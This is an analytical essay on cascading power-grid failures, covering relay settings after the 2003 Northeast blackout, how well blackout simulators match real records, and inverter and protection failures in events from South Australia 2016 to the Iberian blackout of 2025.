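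With FirstEnergy's rating of 1,310 MVA for Sammis–Star, the criterion would have kept the relay from tripping at 51 ohms or more at a lag of 30 degrees. The line's apparent impedance was an estimated 69 ohms, well above this limit. A relay that met the criterion would probably have left the line connected, but the high reactive flow may have pushed the lag well above 30 degrees. A relay with a circular zone centred on 80 degrees and set exactly at the limit would still have tripped at 69 ohms if the lag was about 50 degrees.

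The result also depends on having the right rating. The regional coordinators and American Electric Power used an emergency rating of only 1,076 MVA for the same line. An engineer working from that figure could have set the relay to reach as far as 63 ohms at 30 degrees, much closer to the conditions that afternoon.

A relay whose reach is shortened to meet the standard may miss a distant fault that its neighbours fail to clear, so the standard gives up some dependability for security. Many regions had already accepted this trade-off before 2003 and stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kilovolts and above. NERC's standards were voluntary at the time. Compliance became mandatory in June 2007, as Bhatt and Myrda note in *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast Blackout*.

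PRC-023's effect on blackouts is hard to measure because a relay that stays connected under extreme load leaves no misoperation to count, and emergencies severe enough to test the rule are rare. The calculations for Sammis–Star and the Michigan relays give good reason to expect fewer trips of this kind, but they can't be used to count how many large blackouts the standard has prevented. The rule also doesn't address relays with stuck contacts or wrongly entered settings.

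### What could a simple model have contained?

OPA and Chen and colleagues' hidden failure model both leave out voltage, but they could contain some of the steps that led to the blackout:

| Step on 14 August | In a model with DC power flow and random relay defects |
|---|---|
| Operators unaware of outages | Missing, unless the modeller turns off redispatch |
| Three lines touching trees below their ratings | Possible only as random outages |
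| Overloaded 138-kV lines tripping | Included, without the time they took to sag |
| Sammis–Star tripping on zone 3 | The overload is included, but not the relay's measurement |
| Michigan lines tripping below their ratings | Possible only as random relay defects |
| Power swings and loss of synchronism | Missing |

The first three outages would be very unlikely in either model. In OPA, they could occur together as independent initial outages, but with the 2001 probability of 0.001 per line, the chance of losing those three lines on the same day is one in a billion. In Chen and colleagues' program, Hanna–Juniper couldn't have been the next line to trip, because it was neither overloaded nor connected to either end of Harding–Chamberlin. Neither model includes overgrown trees as a common cause of outages.

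Both models would also have treated the overload on Sammis–Star too simply. Chen and colleagues' program would have removed the line as soon as the overload appeared, 24 minutes before it actually tripped. OPA would have tried redispatching generation first, but the Task Force found that this alone wouldn't have relieved the overloads. OPA would then have had to cut off load around Cleveland and Akron, which FirstEnergy failed to do. A model that assumes competent operators could easily have reduced this event to a local blackout of a few thousand megawatts.

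The Michigan trips are the hardest to explain without voltage. According to the Task Force's simulation, the lines connecting Detroit to the west and north were loaded below their normal ratings until they tripped, so an overload rule would have left them connected. Chen and colleagues' model could trip some of them as hidden failures, but with a probability of 1 percent each, whatever the voltage. Raising that probability would also produce more trips in quiet conditions, when these relays were not a danger.

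A better model of this cascade needs an AC power flow, the relays' settings and the motion of the generators. The Task Force's engineers built a model that advanced in quarter-cycle steps, or 240 steps per second of the blackout. It included relays, generator controls and automatic load shedding, and it closely matched the recordings up to 16:10:40. When the results diverged from the recordings, the engineers looked for a wrongly timed event or one whose importance they had missed. Checking against recordings is a sensible way to reconstruct a blackout, but it isn't possible when predicting a future one.

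## How well do the simulators match real blackouts?

Simulators can reproduce how often blackouts of different sizes occur, but they are less accurate about where outages spread. They usually need adjusting before they can replay a particular blackout. A good match on size is weak evidence that a simulator models relays correctly, since OPA closely matches the sizes of western blackouts without any rule for hidden failures.

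### Blackout sizes in the western grid

The OPA team first compared the model with western records in 2013, using a 1,553-bus network. In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) report that the model matched the records well on blackout size, the number of lines lost and the number of stages in a cascade. The model was less accurate about how fast outages multiplied late in a cascade.

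In 2019, Carreras and colleagues extended the comparison to larger networks. They used NERC's data on blackout sizes and one utility's ten-year record of 8,864 line outages, and had to assume that this utility was representative of the whole West. They took some parameters from data, such as the 7 percent standard deviation of daily peak demand around its seasonal trend, which they based on 304 days of demand in New England. They chose others, including p1, the chance that an overloaded line trips, by running the smallest network for 200,000 simulated days and looking for values that fitted the records.

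A match on the smallest network was therefore weak evidence for the model. The larger networks were a stronger test because Carreras and colleagues kept the same parameters except for the two outage probabilities, which they scaled to the number of lines.

| Network | Outage probabilities | Match with the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1,553 buses | Fitted to the records | Good |
| 2,504 buses | Scaled | Good |
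| 19,402 buses | Scaled | "Fails fairly badly" |
| 4,866, 7,427 and 8,590 buses, made by simplifying the largest network | Scaled | Very good |
| 19,402 buses | Scaled, with p1 ten times lower on tree-like lines | Very good |

The three simplified networks helped locate the problem. Tree-like lines made up 56 percent of the largest network but only 11 percent of the smallest, and the mismatch disappeared when the team merged the tree-like parts into single buses. Carreras and colleagues say they didn't intend the simplified networks to be good models of the western grid. But these networks fitted the records very well, which suggests that the size test isn't very sensitive to the details of the grid.

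### Is the tail a power law?

The models produce blackout sizes that roughly follow a power law, but it is hard to show that real blackouts do. In *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (2016), an IEEE working group that included Bialek, Ciapessoni and Cirio counts about 13 North American blackouts a year above roughly 300 megawatts. The group warns that the data contain errors and gaps, and that reporting practices have changed.

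At that rate, 20 years produce 260 blackouts. If their sizes follow a power law with an exponent of −2, about 26 should exceed 3,000 megawatts, and two or three should exceed 30,000. The western blackout of 10 August 1996 and the Northeast blackout of 2003 were both that large, so the far end of the distribution depends on very few events.

A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, can look much like a power law. Its slope steepens gradually, for example from −1.7 at 1,000 megawatts to −2.3 at 10,000. A few dozen large blackouts aren't enough to distinguish this reliably from a constant slope of −2.

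The choice affects estimates of risk. With an exponent of −2, blackouts of 3,000 to 30,000 megawatts account for as much lost load in total as those of 300 to 3,000. With an exponent of −1.5, the larger blackouts account for about three times as much. If the slope keeps steepening, the largest blackouts contribute less to the total. Bialek and colleagues use the more cautious term "heavy tail", and say that a tool can't be valid for long cascades unless it produces one.

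### How outages multiply

Researchers can also fit a branching process to utility records. This model describes how a cascade grows but doesn't explain individual outages. Its propagation, λ, is the average number of further outages that each outage causes. *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) estimates λ from nine years of outages on a grid with about 200 lines. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) finds that a branching process is consistent with utility data on the total number of lines lost. *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data* (Dobson, 2012) uses the method to predict that total from the number of initial outages.

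The estimate needs only the time of each outage. In their 2015 study, Dobson and colleagues counted a new cascade after any gap of at least an hour between outages and, within a cascade, a new generation after any gap of more than a minute. The propagation at each stage is the number of outages in one generation divided by the number in the generation before.

The researchers used this method to group 10,942 automatic outages from a northwestern utility into 6,687 cascades, about 84 percent of which ended after the first generation. To check that the rest weren't coincidences, they gave every outage a random time and repeated the calculation.

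| Generation | Recorded outages | Outages per outage in the previous generation | Outages with random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,911 | | 9,975 |
| 1 | 1,347 | 0.17 | 841 |
| 2 | 497 | 0.37 | 69 |
| 3 | 272 | 0.55 | 3 |
| 4 | 170 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 5 | 114 | 0.67 | 0 |

The average propagation was 0.28, compared with 0.08 for the random times, but propagation rose steeply as cascades continued. If it had stayed at 0.28, the tenth generation after the initial outages would contain about 0.02 outages, whereas the utility recorded 40.

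OPA failed to match this rise in 2013, and the team has since improved the match in two ways. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) added bad weather to the 1,553-bus model and made initial outages cluster geographically. When one of the new weather parameters was below 0.0002, cascades in bad weather were too short, and above 0.0002 the distribution of their lengths began to drift from the data. The 2019 version had no weather parameters, but Carreras and colleagues still found a satisfactory match over the first 20 stages. The records don't show which version is closer to the truth.

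### Where the next outage happens

Hidden failure models such as Chen and colleagues' expose only lines connected to the one that has just tripped. The utility records show that most cascades don't spread this way from one generation to the next. Dobson and colleagues measured the distance between 2,426 pairs of successive generations, counting the buses along the shortest path:

- In 23 percent of pairs, the same line went out again.
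- In 17 percent, the next outage was on a neighbouring line.
- In 60 percent, it was further away.

Half the steps covered more than 100 miles of line, and one in eight covered more than 400, so the adjoining-lines rule can't account for most of the spread. These distances don't refute Chen and colleagues' model, because it also trips overloaded lines anywhere on the grid.

OPA has the opposite weakness. Dobson and colleagues simulated 16,788 cascades across the West and compared the part within the Northwest with the utility's records. The simulated network was more detailed, so they multiplied its distances by 0.46 to put both on the same scale. With repeat outages left out, the average step was 4.5 buses in OPA and 3.8 in the records. The two agreed at long range, but OPA produced too few steps of one or two buses and too many of four or five.

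Dobson and colleagues name protection problems such as hidden failures, along with parallel lines, as obvious candidates to explain the missing short steps. This is the most direct evidence that omitting relays makes OPA less accurate, but their method makes it hard to confirm. A wrong trip like the one on the Jim Bridger–Goshen line in July 1996 follows the original fault within a tenth of a second, so the method puts both outages in the same generation and doesn't count the distance between them. Only slower wrong trips could account for some of the missing steps.

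*Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) describes the long jumps with a different kind of map, called an influence graph. Each node is a line, and an arrow from one line to another means that the second tends to fail after the first. For each line, the graph estimates how many further outages it causes on average and which lines those are likely to be. When several lines fail together, the outages that follow are divided equally among them. If two lines fail and three follow, each of the two is counted as causing 1.5 outages.

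In a small example with nine lines, one line caused an average of 3.78 further outages, while none of the others caused more than one. Hines and colleagues then simulated the loss of every possible pair of branches on a 2,896-branch model of the Polish grid. Only 3,170 of the 4,191,960 pairs caused any further outage. Most branches never caused a further outage, and a few caused many. They then used the influence graph to generate new cascades, whose distribution of sizes was very similar to that of the original cascades.

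That result shows that the graph summarizes the simulator well, but not that the simulator models Poland's grid accurately. All the cascades came from a program using a DC power flow, so a relay defect missing from the program would also be missing from the graph. An engineer who trusts the simulator can use the graph to quickly find the lines whose improvement would reduce cascades most.

### Replaying one event

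Reproducing the exact order of events in a real blackout is the strictest test, and Bialek and colleagues consider it too strict for general use. A tiny difference in current can determine whether a line trips, and that one trip can change the events that follow. Even the real grid can respond differently to similar faults, as it did on 2 and 3 July 1996.

The best-known case is the blackout of 10 August 1996, which cut off 30,390 megawatts of load and affected 7.5 million customers. Slides from NASPI (2013), an industry group that promotes synchronised grid measurements, compare the recorded power flow between California and Oregon with the flow in the original planning model. Swings in the flow died down in the model but grew on the real grid. Bialek and colleagues report that engineers had to substantially change the component models before the simulation matched the recordings.

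Some of those errors were widespread. Generator testing became mandatory in the western grid in 1996, and NASPI reports that the vast majority of generator models needed revision. Some had the wrong structure, and others had incorrect control settings. The replay was useful because it exposed faults in data that planners relied on for other studies.

Reproducing a past blackout doesn't show that a model will predict the next one. Engineers who adjust thresholds until the model reproduces the known sequence of events may have corrected real errors, or found values that work only for that day. Bialek and colleagues say it isn't clear that such tuning consistently helps with decisions about other cascades. Few researchers can try this tuning, because utilities rarely release complete data from a blackout.

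### Simulators with explicit relays

COSMIC, a simulator from Oregon State University and the University of Vermont, includes much of what OPA leaves out. Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, combined equations for the motion of generators with an AC power flow and five types of relay:

- Overcurrent relays
- Distance relays
- Relays that respond to a line's temperature
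- Relays that cut off load when voltage is low
- Relays that cut off load when frequency is low

The program advances in steps of 0.005 to 1 second. When a measurement crosses a relay's threshold, a timer starts, and the relay acts if the measurement stays past the threshold long enough. The program then updates the network. If the grid has split, the program simulates each island separately.

This allows cascades to speed up, as they did in 2003. In one run on a 39-bus network, two lines tripped at the start, nothing more happened for almost 52 seconds, and then six lines tripped within about a second.

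All of COSMIC's relays work as intended, so it has no hidden failures. It also models only zone 1 of its distance relays, so the published model couldn't have reproduced the zone 3 trips that helped spread the 2003 blackout.

Song and colleagues tested COSMIC by disconnecting 1,200 random pairs of lines on a 2,383-bus model of Poland. In 1,081 cases nothing else happened, and in 88 at least one further event followed. In the other 31, the program couldn't solve its equations and counted the result as a complete blackout.

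The blackout sizes had a heavy tail, as in real blackouts, but those failed calculations strongly affect it. In one version of the test, 2.5 percent of runs lost the entire load of 24,602 megawatts. Those runs account for 615 of the 644 megawatts lost on average, or about 95 percent. Song and colleagues acknowledge that numerical failures greatly increased the size of the blackouts. A failed calculation may mean that the voltage has collapsed, or only that the numerical method didn't work, so the heavy tail is weak evidence that COSMIC is realistic.

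The results also depend on how customers' demand responds to falling voltage. The average loss ranged from 644 to 889 megawatts across four assumptions about that response, with the relays and the grid unchanged.

### Do the simulators agree with each other?

Song and colleagues also compared COSMIC with a simpler simulator that uses a DC power flow. They ran both on 336 pairs of outages known to cause large cascades. They measured agreement as the number of lines that tripped in both models divided by the number that tripped in either. If each model trips ten lines and five are the same, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

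| | COSMIC | DC simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Average load lost | 23,873 MW | 3,040 MW |
| Average number of lines lost | 7.5 | 26.7 |
| Agreement over the whole cascade | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Agreement over the first ten outages | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The models disagree overall partly because their cascades differ in length. If one model trips 7.5 lines and the other trips 26.7, the score can't exceed 0.28 even if the longer list includes every line in the shorter one. Song and colleagues conclude that the models largely agree for the first ten outages. That is generous, since two equally long lists with a score of 0.35 share only about half their lines.

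Other comparisons show the same pattern. Bialek and colleagues describe an Italian test in which a fast simulator agreed well with a detailed one early in a cascade, while lines were slowly overloading, but not later. *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies* (Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, 2018) compares several widely used tools on the same 73-bus test grid. All the tools use the simpler method of calculating a series of steady states instead of continuous motion. Their results showed common trends, but differed enough that an engineer's choice of tool could change the recommendations.

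*Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Dai, Preece and Panteli, 2022) names computing time and unavailable data as the main obstacles to adding detail. Bialek and colleagues found that no existing test grid had all the data a full benchmark needs, and they list relay data among the additions they most want. They concluded that there is "no consistency in results" across the available tools, and that nobody yet knows which mechanisms a model must include.

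Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how well simulators match real blackouts, partly because most of it still compares models with other models. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), which responds to that year's power failure in Spain and Portugal, presents a fast method for predicting which power plants will trip after a disturbance. Across 185 simulated events, the method predicted 124 trips correctly in the first stage of the cascade, with six false alarms. It predicted far too many trips in later stages, with 258 false alarms. The comparison was with detailed simulations of four test systems, so it doesn't show how well the method would have predicted the blackout itself.

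*Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) likewise tests its method on a standard 39-bus grid. *SPARC* (2026) instead uses two real events, the Italian blackout of 2003 and the three-way split of the European grid in 2006. It divides a model of the grid along the boundaries of the real splits and checks whether each part has enough generation to survive. This tests the model's rule for what happens after a split, but not its ability to predict the split. The test also uses power stations from 2026 rather than those running at the time.

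### Why a good fit doesn't identify the cause

Several mechanisms can produce the same distribution of blackout sizes. OPA, Chen and colleagues' model and the Manchester model trip lines for different reasons but have nearly the same power-law exponent. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) proposes that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do. Its simulation of the German grid uses hourly data for 2011 with the real line limits as fixed inputs, and doesn't need the decades of growth and upgrades that produce the heavy tail in OPA.

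Even within one model, the blackout records don't determine a single set of parameters. Carreras and colleagues found several sets that matched the western data reasonably well, although these were fairly close to each other.

To see why this matters for relays, suppose that on two grids each outage causes 0.3 further outages on average, following a Poisson distribution. Hidden failures cause most of those further outages on one grid and few on the other.

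| | Mostly hidden failures | Mostly other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Further outages from hidden failures | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Further outages from everything else | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chance that one outage grows to ten or more | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| The same chance after halving hidden failures | 0.003% | 0.03% |

The two grids have identical distributions of cascade sizes, so data on sizes could never distinguish them. But halving the rate of hidden failures cuts large cascades by about 95 percent on the first grid and by only 45 percent on the second. An engineer needs other evidence to choose between them, such as the causes of individual trips or the result of an actual repair programme.

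Bialek and colleagues point out that a large enough gap between simulated and real statistics shows that something is wrong with a simulation, while a good match doesn't prove it valid. OPA's shortage of short steps is therefore useful evidence of a flaw in the model, though it doesn't show which mechanism to add.

### Which decisions need the detail?

Modellers can reply that they don't need to know why each line trips to estimate the overall risk. If a model gets the spread of failures right, it will also get the distribution of blackout sizes about right, whatever mix of relays, weather and operators caused the failures. Extra detail also adds assumptions, and in COSMIC the treatment of failed calculations affected the results more than any relay did. Carreras and colleagues suggest that OPA may match the western records because it includes engineers' continual efforts to improve the grid,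 which more detailed simulators usually omit.

This is a good defence when the question is about totals and the causes of outages stay roughly the same. A government that wants to know how often to expect a blackout of 10,000 megawatts, or how much emergency capacity to pay for, can use a model fitted to past blackouts. Carreras and colleagues also propose using OPA to judge how transmission upgrades affect long-term blackout risk. That is reasonable for comparing broad strategies but less so for choosing individual lines, because OPA doesn't reproduce the way real outages spread over short distances.

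The defence fails when a decision changes one cause and leaves the others alone. OPA can't be used to estimate what replacing old relays would achieve, because p1 combines relays with operators. A control room also can't use it to judge how risky the grid is this afternoon, and Carreras and colleagues say that their calculations don't address the short-term risk on a fixed grid.

It also fails when utilities install equipment that behaves differently from the old equipment. OPA's p1 reflects the relays, generators and operators in service when utilities collected the data. If a new type of controller responds differently to low voltage, the old value of p1 may be wrong, and this will show up in the outage records only after the controller has been involved in enough disturbances.

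## What happened when inverters with undisclosed settings met grid disturbances?

Since 2016, wind and solar plants have repeatedly cut their output after faults that relays cleared normally, and grid operators' models had not predicted it. One such loss, of 456 megawatts, led to a statewide blackout in South Australia. Another, near Odessa in Texas, reached about 1,700 megawatts. Most of these losses came from settings inside the plants' control equipment. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 also involved unsuitable protection settings, but some were on other equipment, and investigators found several weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage.

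An inverter turns direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. Many modern wind turbines connect through similar electronics. Inverters fall between relays and learned controllers, because engineers wrote their rules but the people simulating the grid often couldn't see those rules.

### Ride-through and black-box models

A short circuit lowers the voltage over a wide area until relays disconnect the faulty line, usually within about a tenth of a second. Ride-through is a plant's ability to stay connected during the dip and then return to normal output. A conventional generator rides through mainly because of its physical properties, while an inverter's ride-through depends on its software.

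*Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the Australian Energy Market Operator's investigation of the blackout, describes how a wind turbine responds to a voltage dip. When voltage at the turbine falls below 80 to 90 percent of normal, the software suspends ordinary control, supports the grid's voltage and then restores power. One commercial turbine can stay connected for 300 milliseconds at 5 percent of normal voltage, but disconnects if the dip is longer or deeper.

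Grid operators study this behaviour with computer models that plant owners supply. Manufacturers treat their control code as a trade secret, so a detailed model usually arrives as a compiled program, or black box. An engineer can feed in a voltage and see the resulting current, but can't read the rules that connect them. The alternative is a standard library model, whose equations are public but only approximate any particular product.

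Models also differ in how finely they represent time. A positive-sequence model treats the three phases of the grid as balanced and leaves out the waveform. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model calculates the waveform, so it can show an overvoltage that lasts a fraction of a cycle. Neither kind will show a plant disconnecting if the manufacturer left the function that disconnects it out of the model.

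### The wind farms that counted voltage dips

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia. Five faults caused six voltage dips in under 90 seconds. Each dip was within the wind turbines' ride-through capability, and at first all the turbines rode through. But many turbines counted their ride-throughs and stopped or disconnected when the count exceeded a limit.

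| Wind farms | Ride-throughs allowed in 120 seconds | Ride-throughs that day | Sustained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, The Bluff, North Brown Hill, Clements Gap | 2 | 3 | 198 MW |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 6 | 194 MW |
| Mt Millar | No such limit | 5 | 65 MW |
| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | None |

Mt Millar's turbines, which had a different design, cut their current to zero during a deep voltage dip and then recovered at only 8 megawatts per second, so regaining 65 megawatts would have taken about eight seconds. High winds and other turbine protection account for roughly 40 megawatts of the total loss.

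The wind farms lost 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds, in a state using 1,826 megawatts. More power flowed in from the neighbouring state of Victoria to replace it. Less than a second after the last wind farm cut its output, protection on the main link to Victoria detected a loss of synchronism and disconnected the link. That removed another 900 megawatts, and frequency fell too fast for automatic load shedding to work. About 850,000 customers lost power. In AEMO's simulations, South Australia stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms kept their output.

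AEMO had not known about the limit because none of the models it had received for the affected wind farms included it. Its usual checks were also unlikely to reveal the limit. Deliberately causing a fault on the grid is risky, so engineers normally compare a model with recordings of faults that happen to occur. A model that did not count faults would still match recordings of isolated faults. AEMO knew of no earlier case, in Australia or elsewhere, in which repeated faults had caused this problem.

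The hidden failure models would have represented the counter badly. In Chen and colleagues' program, a relay can trip wrongly only on its first exposure, whereas a turbine with a counter gets closer to stopping each time it rides through a dip. The wind farms' responses were also not independent, because the same run of dips took eight farms past their limits.

The limit protected the turbines from mechanical stress and gave the resistors that absorb surplus energy during a voltage dip time to cool. The owners told AEMO they could raise the limit somewhat without harming the equipment, and they soon did so. From 3 October until then, AEMO operated the grid on the assumption that it could lose several wind farms at once. Another owner found a similar function in turbines that had not been running on the day of the blackout.

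AEMO also found a more traditional defect at one wind farm. The current sensors for the voltage-support equipment had reversed polarity, so the equipment responded wrongly.

### Data centres with the same kind of counter

Electronic equipment on the demand side can behave the same way. On 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic attempts to reconnect the line produced six faults in quick succession, and data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own backup power.

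NERC's January 2025 incident review traced much of this to the data centres' uninterruptible power supplies, which keep computers running when grid voltage drops. Typically, the controls count voltage dips and, after three within a minute, switch the data centre to backup power, where it stays until someone reconnects it manually. Losing so much demand leaves too much generation on the grid, so frequency and voltage rise. Operators kept the grid stable, but NERC pointed out that planners had long prepared for sudden losses of generation, not for simultaneous losses of load on this scale.

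### Solar plants that misread a fault

Six weeks before the South Australian blackout, a fault on a 500-kilovolt line during the Blue Cut wildfire in Southern California caused solar plants to cut their output by about 1,200 megawatts. NERC published the official investigation as the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The investigators gathered data on 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018). The reported causes of the cuts included low frequency, low voltage, high voltage and excessive direct current.

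ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* summarises the two main problems that further analysis found. Some inverters stopped supplying current because they had measured the frequency wrongly. Others stopped because they were set to do so whenever voltage was outside 90 to 110 percent of normal. The second group's response was closer to a correct but unwanted operation than to a malfunction.

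A fault can produce a false frequency reading by making the phase angle of the voltage jump. Frequency is the rate at which this angle advances, and at 60 hertz it advances 360 degrees in a sixtieth of a second. If the angle jumps by 15 degrees, a measurement taken over a single cycle is wrong by 15/360 × 60, or 2.5 hertz. The inverter would read 57.5 or 62.5 hertz although the grid's frequency had hardly changed. Measuring over ten cycles reduces the error to 0.25 hertz but delays the response to a real change.

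A similar loss followed in Texas on 9 May 2021, when solar output near Odessa fell by more than 1,100 megawatts after a fault that protection had cleared normally. In its *Odessa Disturbance Report* (2021), NERC reported that the affected plants were up to 200 miles from the fault, far beyond the lines covered by the adjoining-lines rule in the early hidden failure models. NERC called for validation of the models used to study the system.

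On 4 June 2022, a surge arrester fault in the same area caused a larger loss. ERCOT (2022), the Texas grid operator, counted 1,709 megawatts of lost solar output at 14 sites, nine of which had also lost output in 2021. Inverters from one manufacturer accounted for 62 percent of the loss in 2021 and 65 percent in 2022. These shares don't prove that its inverters performed worse than others, since a manufacturer with more equipment in the area would account for more of the loss.

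ERCOT's *IBRTF Report To ROS* (2022) gives a preliminary figure of 853 megawatts of conventional generation lost at the same time, so the problem wasn't confined to solar. The report also says the recorded voltages stayed within the range where Texas rules forbid plants to trip.

ERCOT (2022) traced 385 megawatts of the lost solar output, at three sites, to protection that disconnected the inverter after a sudden jump in phase angle. This protection guards against islanding, in which a solar plant keeps a section of line live after the rest of the grid has disconnected from it. On local distribution lines, islanding could injure a repair worker. The function has no purpose on the transmission grid and the inverter itself doesn't require it, but inverters must have it to pass a product certification. The manufacturer recommended raising the threshold from 15 to 35 degrees or turning the function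 off, and each plant's owner had to request the change.

NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Illustrates Need for Immediate Industry Action on Inverter-Based Resources* described the two events as nearly identical. As with the Goshen relay in July 1996, the same equipment failed again before engineers had corrected it, although this time they had more than a year to do so, rather than a day. Newer plants also failed. Quint (2022), in *NERC Disturbance Reports and Guidelines*, attributed more than 900 megawatts of lost output to plants that had entered service since late 2020.

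### How accurate were the submitted models?

ESIG's *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* reports that no positive-sequence or EMT model reproduced how its plant had behaved in the second Odessa event, which involved roughly 1,700 megawatts of solar plants.

The test covered only plants that had failed to ride through, so models of plants that stayed connected might have been accurate. But a planner can't tell in advance which plants will stay connected, and a study using the submitted models would have overstated the grid's stability.

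The consultancy summary TRC's *Insights from the Odessa II Power System Disturbance* lists several reasons for the errors:

- Standard library models that didn't match the actual controls
- Wrong parameter values
- Missing protection or control functions
- No checks on the quality of the models

Secrecy explains only some of these errors. An engineer can read all of an open library model and still not know that the real inverter trips after a 15-degree phase jump. A black-box model may have the exact code but outdated parameters, because someone changed a setting at the plant and nobody updated the model. Publishing manufacturers' code would therefore leave many of the errors in place. A reliable record of each plant's settings would correct some of them without revealing trade secrets.

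### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in the first European blackout caused by cascading overvoltage. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up a 49-member expert panel to investigate. The panel found many interacting causes, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises its final report.

Long, lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it. Most of Spain's renewable plants operated with a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the active power they produced, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts absorbs only 12 units if its output drops to 60 megawatts, and the voltage rises. If the plant disconnects,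 it absorbs nothing, and the voltage rises further.

Two episodes of oscillation in the half hour before the blackout made conditions worse. Operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report, says that large renewable plants then reduced their output by about 500 megawatts from 12:32, taking some of their reactive power absorption with them. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides for the panel's press briefing, shows three large losses that followed:

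| Time | Lost generation | Where | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada | Wind, solar panels and solar thermal |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz | Solar panels and solar thermal |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW | Five provinces | Wind and solar panels |

Each loss pushed the voltage higher and triggered more disconnections. By 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Load shedding operated as designed but couldn't help, because it was meant for a shortage of generation and a falling frequency. Cutting load also tends to raise the voltage further.

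The inverters' own protection was only part of this. At Granada, overvoltage protection tripped a transformer that connected several plants to the grid, disconnecting the plants. Solar thermal stations use steam turbines and don't need inverters. Rooftop solar systems did trip on high voltage, according to data from two inverter manufacturers. Neither the national nor the local grid operators could see most of these systems. The panel described the first oscillation as converter-driven, but didn't consider either oscillation a direct cause of the blackout.

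Conventional power stations contributed too. Several large ones absorbed the required amount of reactive power less than 75 percent of the time. Shunt reactors that could have helped were disconnected, and operators did not have time to switch them on manually. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* quotes ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, as saying the problem was voltage control, not renewables.

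Even COSMIC, which models voltage, could not have produced this cascade, because none of its relays disconnects equipment when voltage is too high.

### Did the Iberian trips follow the rules?

The panel found that many protection settings either broke the applicable rules or met them but didn't suit the grid's needs. Some generators had overvoltage thresholds below the required level, and some tripped instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Others measured the voltage inside the plant's network, where it could be higher than at the connection to the grid.

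Digital Substation, a trade publication for protection engineers, reports that at least ten trips did not comply. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), counts at least nine incorrect disconnections.

A plant could also follow the rules and still make the cascade worse. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so an older plant could legally disconnect as soon as the voltage exceeded the grid's operating limit. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have prevented such an unwanted correct operation.

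The cause of some trips is still unknown. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that in its interim findings of October 2025, the panel couldn't explain most of the disconnections in the last group of about 930 megawatts. Changes in frequency suggested that the real loss might have been more than 1,100 megawatts. pv magazine notes that missing data still prevented the panel from finding the cause of some disconnections in its final report, and that the two inverter manufacturers had provided their data voluntarily.

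Responsibility is also in dispute. Red Eléctrica maintains that it did not fail. It says that the grid met the N-1 rule, that transmission voltages were within their limits when the incorrect trips began, and that the nine trips amounted to at least an "N-9" event. It also cites simulations from the final report in which the blackout did not occur when conventional generators absorbed more reactive power.

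The N-9 argument is weaker than it sounds, because these plants were all responding to the same rise in voltage. Staying within the limits is also a weak defence, because the panel listed the narrow margin between those limits and the generators' trip points among the causes. But Red Eléctrica could reasonably expect generators to obey the rules, and the simulations support its claim that better generator performance would have mattered.

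The panel did not assign legal responsibility. The Spanish regulator, CNMC (2026), announced proceedings over suspected breaches on 17 April 2026. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports 19 cases against power plants, and the regulator opened another against Red Eléctrica. Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout* says that the cases do not by themselves attribute the blackout to the companies. It also says they can last nine to eighteen months, so the longest could continue until late 2027.

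### Have the rules caught up?

Voluntary action came first in North America, but it did not solve the problem. NERC issued an alert about inverter settings after Blue Cut, but the two Odessa events followed. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* then described another widespread loss of solar output, in Utah on 10 April 2023, and noted that many earlier reports had covered similar unexpected losses.

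Binding rules have taken longer. In November 2022, FERC, the US federal energy regulator, proposed new standards for data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and plant performance in *Reliability Standards to Address Inverter-Based Resources*. It ordered NERC to develop them in October 2023.

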